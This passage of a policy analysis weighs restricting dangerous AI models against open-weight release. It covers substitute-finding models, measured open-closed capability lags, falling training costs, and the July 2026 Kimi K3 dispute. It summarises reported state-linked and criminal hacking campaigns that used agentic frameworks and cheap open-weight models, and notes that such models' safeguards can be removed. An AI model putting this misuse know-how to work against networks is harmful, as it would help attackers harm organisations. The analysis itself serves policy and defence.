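Commey turns this reasoning into a small model. He assumes that each kind of actor finds an adequate substitute for the task at a constant rate λ (lambda) per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. Suppose an attacker finds substitutes at a rate of 0.60 through rivals' releases and 0.35 through all other routes combined. The total rate is 0.95, and the average wait is about 13 months. If the developer closed all the other routes, the rate would fall to 0.60 and the wait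 would rise to 20 months.

With a constant rate, the chance that an actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the actor has found one is therefore 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises that chance to one, since everybody then has the model. Commey multiplies the difference by q, the usefulness of the capability to that actor, to get the gain from release:

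$$\Delta C = q \times \left[1 - (1 - e^{-\lambda t})\right] = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

In his illustrative baseline, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 per year and sophisticated attackers at 0.95. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), releasing it adds about 0.50 to defenders' expected capability a year later and about 0.39 to that of sophisticated attackers. Defenders gain more because fewer of them would have found a substitute by then. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly 1 if they have no substitute.

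The ranking of attackers and defenders is easy to reverse. The table gives the gains after one year under four sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Sophisticated attackers' gain | Defenders' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates (attackers 0.95, defenders 0.70), equal usefulness | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Baseline rates, with Commey's baseline usefulness (attackers 1.10, defenders 0.95) | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Attackers find substitutes slowly (0.2), defenders quickly (1.5), equal usefulness | 0.82 | 0.22 |
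| Attackers find substitutes quickly (2.0), defenders slowly (0.5), but the model is five times as useful to attackers | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Commey assumed every rate and usefulness figure in this table, and nobody has measured them. The quantities he lists as unknown include the time attackers need to find a substitute, and the time and cost for defenders to obtain one they can legally use. The table can show which facts would settle an argument, but it isn't evidence for either side.

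Commey's other result covers the whole period of a restriction instead of a single date. It counts access that comes later as worth less, using a discount rate ρ (rho). An actor who finds a substitute at time T and keeps it has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over the possible values of T gives

$$A = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda + \rho)}$$

compared with 1/ρ for an actor who has the model from the start. Under a restriction, then, an actor keeps a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the access that immediate release would have given. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, sophisticated attackers keep 73% and defenders 67%. Whatever the discount rate, the side that finds substitutes faster keeps more, so a restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders'.

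This is true only on average. At the baseline rates, a defender would still find a substitute before a sophisticated attacker in about 42% of cases. Commey also stresses that the advantage in access does not prove that release is better, because neither result includes the harm or protection that comes from the access. A defender's gain of 0.50 has to make up for a sophisticated attacker's gain of 0.39 and a gain of nearly 1 for each opportunistic attacker, of whom there may be many.

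The effect of release also depends on the date a reviewer picks. After one month, release adds more than 0.9 for every group, because hardly anyone would have found a substitute. After three years, it adds only 0.06 for sophisticated attackers and 0.12 for defenders, but still nearly 1 for opportunistic attackers with no alternative, so in this model a long restriction mostly holds back opportunists.

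Two of the assumptions seem doubtful for AI. Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find their substitutes independently, which he acknowledges rules out shocks common to both. But the main way to get a substitute is through a rival's release, which is a common shock. When Moonshot publishes weights, everyone can download them on the same day, and the remaining gap between attackers and defenders comes from who has the chips and staff to use them. Commey also assumes a constant rate, which makes a substitute as likely to turn up in the first week as in any later week, whereas open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones after some months. A more realistic rate would stay near zero for a while and then rise steeply. A restriction would delay almost everyone until that rise, and after it only people who couldn't run the new model.

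The rate at which attackers or defenders find substitutes for one capability also can't be assumed to hold for another. In Commey's account, each side chooses how hard to search, and an attacker who values a capability more searches harder and finds a substitute sooner. A government might tolerate a long wait for a model that writes slightly better scam emails, but it would probably spend heavily to avoid waiting for one that takes over networks.

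An attacker who already has an adequate substitute gains nothing from the release of another model, so restricting that model does not hinder them, though it may still hinder defenders. The value of a restriction therefore depends heavily on whether real attackers have such substitutes.

### Who has misused open-weight models

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 2026) describes a spying campaign that used DeepSeek and another commercial language model. CrowdStrike links the group, which it calls Vapor Panda, to China. The group used ARTEX, free software that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. A human chose the targets and stepped in at decision points. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group attacked more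 than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries over 11 days.

Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, gives a headline figure of 140 compromised targets, but CrowdStrike confirmed intruder activity after break-ins at nine organisations. Nine is the safer number to use.

If DeepSeek had never published a model, Vapor Panda would probably have used another one, perhaps with more effort. The group was already using a second model. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The group also didn't depend on AI for everything. When it targeted a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory that contained authentication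 keys.

AI still made a difference. CrowdStrike had not seen Vapor Panda use AI tools before, and the group's list of targets grew when it did. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes the company's judgement that such tools let "small teams" spread their intrusions across many targets at once. Any one model may add little risk here while all of them together have a large effect. This is a problem for a developer deciding alone whether to restrict access, because its own restraint would have changed very little, and the same is true of every other developer.

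The campaign's implications for open weights depend on where the model ran. If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own servers, the company could have cut the group off, and the case is about a host that failed to police its customers. If the group ran a downloaded copy, nobody could have cut it off. A second campaign, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, may be a better example of attackers using open weights. Help Net Security reports that the security company Kaspersky found the language model running on the attackers' own control server. If that means the model itself, and not just the software that sends it requests, the attackers probably had downloaded weights. They also had some skill of their own, because they broke in by hand and brought in the AI agent about two weeks later.

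Analysts at TeamT5 told Bloomberg that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, and another used it to map a company's internet domains. The analysts say hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap and customisable and has weak barriers against cyber misuse. Hackers also want Western models, but find their safeguards much harder to get past. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which it believes costs too much for these groups to run.

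So the attackers chose a model that was good enough over the strongest open-weight one. Withholding a leading model would hardly delay routine work such as reconnaissance, which weaker models can already do. It could cause a real delay for tasks that only the leading models can do, such as taking over a large network without human help, because DeepSeek might not be an adequate substitute. A reviewer who asks only whether attackers "have AI" will miss this difference.

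There is less evidence about opportunistic attackers, but it matters more because a restriction is most likely to stop them. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes an earlier campaign in which an attacker stole data from financial institutions. iTnews reports that CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably responsible. Google's threat researchers have seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August. Rohit Nambiar, one of the researchers, called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for people who run other people's tools without much skill. If he is right, a link to a state doesn't reliably indicate that an attacker is sophisticated.

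These cases suggest that Commey's near-zero rate for opportunistic attackers is too low for cyber attacks, at least today. For a lone attacker, a free framework and a cheap open-weight model can already substitute for part of what a leading model offers. Attackers can remove the safeguards on open weights, although these may still deter a casual user. Withdrawing the software after release doesn't help much either. ARTEX's developer took down the original code in October because of its misuse, but copies still circulate, along with a commercial edition.

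The two kinds of attacker still differ in what they can afford. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices the AI Security Institute used for its tests in July, a run of that size would cost very roughly $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.5. The difference would hardly matter to a spy agency, but it certainly would to someone working alone who attacks two hundred organisations in the hope that one pays. A restriction that leaves attackers only expensive substitutes may therefore still stop many opportunists.

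All of this evidence comes from security companies and covers only the attacks they caught. Most of it concerns Chinese-speaking groups, partly because TeamT5 and CrowdStrike watch them closely. We can learn little from it about criminals elsewhere and nothing about biology, where an attacker would need a different substitute because a model that plans network intrusions doesn't help with growing a virus.

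### The defenders who would have to wait

Defenders differ from one another as much as attackers do. When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in, it switched almost at once to the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Running the model on its own machines also kept evidence of the attack from reaching an outside company. But Hugging Face's business is distributing AI models. A small hospital in the same position would need suitable hardware, someone who could set the model up and perhaps a lawyer's opinion on whether it may use a Chinese model. Smaller models run on less powerful hardware (the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory), but they are also less capable.

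Commey cautions that the Hugging Face case cannot show how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work or how long it takes to get a refusal overturned. A developer could measure both from its own records. It could also ask hospitals, water companies and the volunteers who maintain widely used software what they would use without its model and how soon they could start using it. Defenders' rates are easier to estimate than attackers' because defenders will answer these questions.

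If a developer gives vetted defenders supervised access, they no longer have to look for a substitute, and a public release adds much less for them. With Commey's baseline rates and equal usefulness, supervised access for a little over a fifth of defenders would be enough to lower the average defender's gain from release from 0.50 to 0.39, the same as sophisticated attackers' gain. This calculation gives all defenders equal weight. If the developer admits large banks and technology companies, which could have found a substitute quickly anyway, the restriction will still delay the schools and hospitals that have the fewest alternatives.

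## Estimate how long the restriction would hold

Whoever imposes a restriction needs a rough idea of how long it will delay attackers, because a three-year delay can justify burdens on defenders that a three-month delay can't. Some people think governments could keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists for years. Others expect any capability to become cheap soon after it first appears, whatever governments do.

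### A plan modelled on weapons control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes one of the more detailed plans for a long restriction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a training data supplier, at the time. The plan is meant to stop terrorist groups and small pariah states from getting AI that could help them build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. It follows the precedent of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, for which governments control materials, keep know-how secret and screen customers, and it includes an AI counterpart to each of these measures.

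For materials, they would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and officials would check that owners had taken obsolete chips out of use. A chip can also determine which country it is in by timing signals between itself and known landmarks, and it could shut itself down if a smuggler moved it.

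To restrict know-how, AI companies would protect their weights and research ideas from theft. Hendrycks and his co-authors aim to stop well-funded terrorists and rogue employees, but think keeping out the most capable states is implausible. Keeping them out would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of research staff at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry more about publication than about theft by a superpower, because published weights also reach terrorists, who are far more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. They therefore suggest an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

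The third part covers the models that companies offer to the public. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also filter requests and answers, and check customers' identities so that a working virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be partly liable for catastrophic misuse. This part works only while nobody publishes or leaks the weights.

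### Why a ban on a fixed capability has to keep growing

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that a strategy of this kind would be both ineffective and harmful to freedom. Toner, an AI policy researcher who used to sit on OpenAI's board, accepts the danger. She agrees that advanced AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that somebody will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. Her objection to a lasting ban goes roughly like this:

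1. The best model costs more to train each year, because developers keep using more computing power.
2. Once a developer has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching that level again falls quickly.
3. The danger from terrorists comes from a fixed level. A model that can help a novice attack the power grid stays dangerous after better models appear.
4. Each year, therefore, more people can afford a model at the dangerous level, and a ban has to reach all of them.
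5. Enforcement becomes more intrusive and less effective as their number grows.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear technology hasn't developed like that, which is one reason controls on it have been practical.

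Toner's argument applies only to what she calls fixed-capability targets, meaning policies that try to keep a particular ability out of the wrong hands. It doesn't apply to frontier targets, which concern whatever systems are most advanced at the time. A government that wants to limit how many countries can train the world's best model can concentrate on the largest data centres, which may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. She thinks export controls are realistic for that purpose but useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, so she would keep parts of the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* but aim them at rival states.

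The two sides are closer than Toner suggests. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely, but in the April 2025 version of their paper they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner wants to use a delay for the same purpose. They still disagree about how much control over chips and data centres a government should impose to gain that time. The answer depends on how fast the cost falls, which Toner doesn't estimate, though her argument requires it. If costs fell slowly enough, and nobody published the weights, a ban might last long enough to justify a good deal of intrusion.

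### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes that governments use what she calls the adaptation buffer instead of a lasting ban. The buffer is the period between when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and when it becomes widely available. Society can use that time to prepare, with or without AI.

The buffer can be longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models because it starts when testers forecast the capability. If they forecast it three months before any model has it, and an open-weight model has it six months after the first closed model does, defenders get nine months. Toner wants to lengthen the buffer at both ends, with better forecasts and limited delays to publication. She supports the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private while open equivalents follow months or years later.

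At the time of writing, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had just said that its models were "on the cusp" of doing this. A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave novices little measurable help, so the warning seems to have come early. An early warning is useful here as long as people don't decide it was false because the months after it were quiet.

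Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. She says she doesn't like our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Even a single threat could defeat the strategy if the buffer is very short, or if the people who run critical infrastructure can't change their security practices in time. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument also excludes the danger that people lose control of AI systems more capable than they are. Societies have long experience of adapting when criminals get new tools, but none of adapting to such systems, so a reviewer who fears loss of control can't rely on her argument.

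### How researchers measure the lag

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. For each recent open-weight model, it looked for an older closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a technically minded newcomer could solve to ones that usually need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

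GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, on the long simulated network attack, "The Last Ones". The institute concluded from these comparisons that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

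Those headline figures describe the best open-weight model on each test. V4-Pro did worse in the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models for cyber work, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was longer than seven months. But a full run cost only $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model. On short tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These prices help explain why hackers already use DeepSeek's models for routine work.

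The institute gives several reasons for caution. It has only a few network simulations, so it treats that comparison as weaker evidence than the one on short tasks. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. It calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers. It also tested only cyber skills, so a reviewer can't apply the result to biology.

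Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures general ability instead. It combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than it. The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index. An earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025 found a gap of three months.

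The estimated gap depends a good deal on how "not clearly better" is defined. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. These scores are best estimates, each uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 could still pass the 5% test. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average gap rose from four months to six.

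Epoch also gives two reasons why even six months may be an underestimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The index also leaves out models with too few public results, and companies sometimes hold back their most capable models. This second problem is serious for anyone reviewing a restriction, because the index may miss models that companies withhold as too dangerous.

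### What the later figures add

More recent estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes a study from 16 October 2026 that uses a version of the index for cyber skills. On that version, the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Period or date of the estimate | Capability | Lag |
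|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 with the stricter test |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
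| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates in this table support a lag of between a few months and most of a year for cyber skills, and none of them covers biology. They don't establish a trend, because the institute's figures fell between 2025 and 2026 while Epoch's general figures rose slightly, and the October estimate uses a different method from the July one.

Government testers have found that the remaining gap can be large. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and the AI Security Institute later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, which included exploiting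 real flaws in the Chrome browser. It also helped with the attacks without refusing.

### Why an average lag can mislead

If the model under review is a big advance, the time open-weight models take to match it could be quite different from the lag measured for past closed models. The AI Security Institute says its result can't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, they would do so between August and November. Epoch's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 at roughly the closed frontier of that spring, so an error of a few weeks could change whether it appears to have matched Mythos Preview or only the models before it. Testing GLM-5.3 on the same simulated attacks would be a better way to find out.

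The lag also depends on whether the developer is restricting access to a hosted model or to its weights. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, and later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers through its API. The two models did about equally well in "The Last Ones". So the restriction on Mythos Preview left the public without a comparable hosted model for only a few weeks, although OpenAI could still monitor how people used GPT-5.5. Comparable weights that anyone could download would take longer to appear. Anyone who cites "the lag" to support a restriction should say which of these delays they mean.

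A lag can also shrink without any new model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the simulated attack and then stalled. The institute couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, better software around the model might fix it, and everyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 would benefit at once. Toner worries about this kind of sudden improvement, and attack frameworks such as ARTEX are an obvious source for it.

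For some tasks, withholding a closed model will no longer stop people from getting the ability, whatever the average lag is. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release, and the attacks would need only one click from the victim.

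### Downloadable is not the same as usable

After an open-weight release, some actors can use the capability sooner than others. Commey treats the publication of the weights and their effective use as separate events. In his model, an actor begins to use the capability when it either finds a substitute on its own or gets the published weights to work, whichever comes first. For a very large model such as Kimi K3, which has a recommended minimum of 64 specialised chips, getting the weights to work may take a long time.

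Renting weakens this barrier. Suppose one such chip rents for $3 an hour. Then 64 of them cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. An organised criminal group or a medium-sized company could pay that for a few days. But an attacker has to find a cloud provider willing to rent out that much hardware, give it a name and a means of payment, and hope it doesn't investigate. Paying a company that hosts the model for others costs much less, but lets that company monitor how the customer uses it. The need for hardware therefore leaves some control in place after the weights are public, as long as cloud companies check who their customers are.

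The barrier also falls over time. An Epoch study from August 2025 found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of the best models within a year or less. Toner's looser estimate is that a task that needed a world-class data centre can often run on a good gaming laptop after only a couple of years.

A reviewer should therefore estimate a separate date for each kind of user. If these patterns hold, a state agency with its own data centre can use a new cyber capability four to seven months after it first appears in a closed model, unless it finds a quicker route. A lone attacker with a single gaming computer would wait perhaps a year or two, and a small clinic that wants to run a model with that capability on its own machines would wait at least as long.

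### How quickly a capability becomes cheap to reproduce

All these lags apply only if somebody publishes the weights. If every developer that had a dangerous capability kept it private and prevented theft, other people would have to train their own model, and the restriction would last until they could afford to.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years. This is the same as halving every six months. If the cost halves every H months, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

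$$t = H \times \log_2\left(\frac{C_0}{C_1}\right)$$

Suppose a capability costs $1 million to reproduce today. To reach $10,000, the cost has to fall 100-fold, which takes about 6.64 halvings. If the cost halves every six months, that takes about 40 months. Progress at half that speed always doubles the wait, so if the cost halves once a year, it takes about 80 months.

Kembery also cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better training methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance every 8.4 months. The plausible range is 5.3 to 13 months.

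| Assumed rate | Months from $1 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Cost halves every 6 months (1,000-fold in five years) | 40 |
| Half that rate | 80 |
| Better training methods only, chip prices unchanged | 56 |
| The same, at the fast end of the range | 35 |
| The same, at the slow end of the range | 86 |

The range in the last two rows, from about three years to more than seven, is wide enough to change a policy. It comes from one study of language models in general, and nobody knows whether the cost of a particular dangerous skill falls at the average rate. The trends also date from 2024 or earlier and leave out distillation, which could shorten the time a restriction holds.

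Even so, at the faster rate, it would take about 40 months before a group with $1 million could afford to train a model that costs $100 million, and another 40 before a person with $10,000 could. Toner is right that a permanent ban on a fixed capability would fail. But if falling costs were the only thing weakening it, a ban would hold for years against most terrorists, long enough to build a lot of defences. The measured lag is only a few months because a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, choose to publish models that cost them millions. If they stopped, as Alibaba did when it kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private, a restriction could last several times as long.

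## Account for rival laboratories and governments that release anyway

Companies that publish strong models have their own reasons for doing so, and another developer's caution doesn't remove them. A developer considering withholding a dangerous model therefore has to estimate how likely it is that someone else will publish an equally capable one, and whether its own decision would change that likelihood.

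Suppose n rivals could each publish an equivalent model within a year, and each does so with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is

$$P(\text{no equivalent release}) = (1-p)^n$$

If each rival has an independent 30% chance of releasing the capability within the year, the chance that none does is 49% with two rivals, 17% with five and 3% with ten. With five rivals, the cautious developer will probably fail to keep the capability off the internet for the full year, even though each rival is more likely than not to hold back. When any member of a group can act alone, the least cautious member decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

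However, rivals' decisions partly depend on what the leading developers do. If those developers withhold their models, a company that publishes has the market for strong free models to itself, which makes publishing more rewarding. Their restraint can also discourage publishing, because a company that publishes mainly to keep up with a competitor has less reason to do so if the competitor stops.

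The formula also counts only rivals that can match the model. If a developer is well ahead, its restraint works until a rival catches up. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, British and American government testers had just found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. Its release therefore did little to undo the restriction on Claude Mythos Preview.

### What a developer gains by publishing

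The most obvious gain from open release is users. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said he wants to win them by being more open and more widely available than the American companies, according to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says Chinese companies that were behind the leaders gave up revenue in exchange for users around the world, a recognised brand and the trust that comes from letting people inspect the product. A Chinese state-media report in 24 Chasa's *Китайските модели с отворен код се интегрират дълбоко в реалната икономика* puts Chinese models at 41% of worldwide open-model downloads. State media has a motive to exaggerate, and downloads don't measure regular use, but few people dispute that Chinese models are popular.

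A popular model can become a standard because programmers write tools for the models people already use, and those tools make the same developer's next model the easiest to adopt. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3 has an unusual internal design, and that Moonshot was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers before the release so that their systems would run it properly. Nvidia has a similar interest as a hardware maker. In March 2026 it formed the Nemotron Coalition with Mistral, Perplexity and other developers to build open models together, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

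Publishing a model's weights also hurts competitors that charge for access. Any cloud company can then offer the model without having paid to train it, so the price falls towards the cost of running the chips. This also limits what the publisher can charge. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Mynavi News' *Fable 5 / GPT 5.6 Solに肉薄、2.8兆パラメータに到達した「Kimi K3」公開* (2026), and other hosts are free to undercut it. A challenger gives up much less by publishing than the market leader would, because the leader has more paying customers to lose. This is one reason to expect that some developer just behind the frontier will nearly always want to publish.

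Governments gain influence from the release of open models, because a country whose businesses and universities build on Chinese models has a reason to stay on good terms with China. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, though The Wire China notes that he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech. American officials and companies make the same argument for American models, and the July letter defending open weights has "American AI Leadership" in its title.

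### How public money makes release cheaper

A company that gives away an expensive product needs someone to cover the loss. Private investors often do, but governments also provide funding, and some kinds of government funding lead to a release more directly than others.

State investment funds can wait longer than most private investors for a profit. China set up the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, roughly $48 billion, and added a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. Governments also subsidise computing, which lowers the cost of training and running a model. Shanghai's city government announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in July 2025. The European Commission's InvestAI plan, from February 2025, aims to raise €200 billion from public and private sources, including €20 billion for very large AI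 data centres. In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, of which $39 billion was for chip factories.

Government contracts give a developer a customer before its product is proven. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such contracts mostly support closed models, because a government can buy a service without the weights being public.

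Governments also pay for models on condition that the developer publishes the weights. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for scientists, and Nvidia added $77 million. The European Union's OpenEuroLLM project has a budget of about €37 million. Both projects' budgets are small next to the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop, so neither project is likely to make a frontier capability public by itself.

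These figures cover different things over different periods, and most are commitments, so they can't show which government spends more on AI. They also don't show that public money paid for a particular release, though US officials have alleged something close to that. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), if the officials are right about distillation, Chinese companies built comparable systems cheaply and then sold subsidised versions in Western markets. Both claims still need proof. The companies behind the July letter want the American government to fund more computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared data and testing tools.

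For someone estimating p, public money matters mainly because it keeps companies publishing after investors would have told them to start charging.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Parts of the US government wanted to restrict foreign open models well before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from using their models without a licence. According to PPC Land's summary of the same reporting, the White House also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared these measures would stifle innovation stopped all of them.

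Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opening hosted access immediately and promising the weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. Within a day it had passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for front-end coding, though Moonshot said it still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Shares in AI companies fell that month.

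The proposals for restrictions returned immediately. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States then had no detailed safety standards for its own models. By then the administration preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

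On 24 July technology companies published their open letter. Writing in Fortune that day, Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google and OpenAI, which had joined over the first weekend. The signatories mainly ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, which they argue would weaken competition or drive innovation overseas. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and ask the government to address unlawful copying through narrower legal measures. The letter never mentions China, though the models the government was considering banning were Chinese.

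Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights, so nearly all of this argument took place before anyone outside Moonshot could download the model. His best point against a ban, in Anthropic's statement, is that it would stop American businesses from using a Chinese model while criminals and foreign spy agencies carried on using it. This seems right. A selective ban could protect American companies from hidden flaws in a foreign model or dependence on its supplier, but it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse and would take a cheap tool away from defenders.

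Amodei makes three proposals to address two separate fears. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to that danger, because the worst model might be one that a government trains in secret. To counter it, he proposes chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He also fears misuse by attackers, so he wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models.

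An American regulator can't make Moonshot take a test before it publishes, which is a problem for the third proposal. Amodei accepts this and says testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because it would also be a victim of them. Distillation is also hard to police. Anthropic bans the accounts it catches, but PPC Land reports that the company often finds them only after they have collected a great deal of data, and the copiers use many fake accounts.

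Critics also doubt that Anthropic's position is as far from a ban as Amodei claims. An essay in Just Security, an American law and policy publication, argues that his distillation policy would let the government ban Chinese models based on unproven allegations while approving open models from everyone else. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Both that report and Amodei's denial could be true, because he denied only that Anthropic had advocated banning open weights as a category.

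All the main parties stood to gain from the outcome they asked for.

| Party | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Published Kimi K3 | Sells subscriptions and hosted access, and gains users from free weights |
| Nvidia and AMD | Signed the letter | Sell chips to people who run the models |
| Microsoft and Google | Signed the letter | Sell access to open models through their cloud services; Google also develops its own |
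| Companies such as Uber and Spotify | Signed the letter | Would pay less for AI if suppliers had to compete harder |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter, but reportedly lobbied against Chinese open models | Loses customers to cheaper models, though it also publishes some of its own |
| Anthropic | Opposed a blanket ban; wanted chip controls, action on distillation and tests | Loses customers to cheaper models, and would gain if their developers fell behind |

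These interests help to predict behaviour, though they don't settle who is right. A developer estimating what its rivals will do should give more weight to what they gain by publishing than to the letters they sign.

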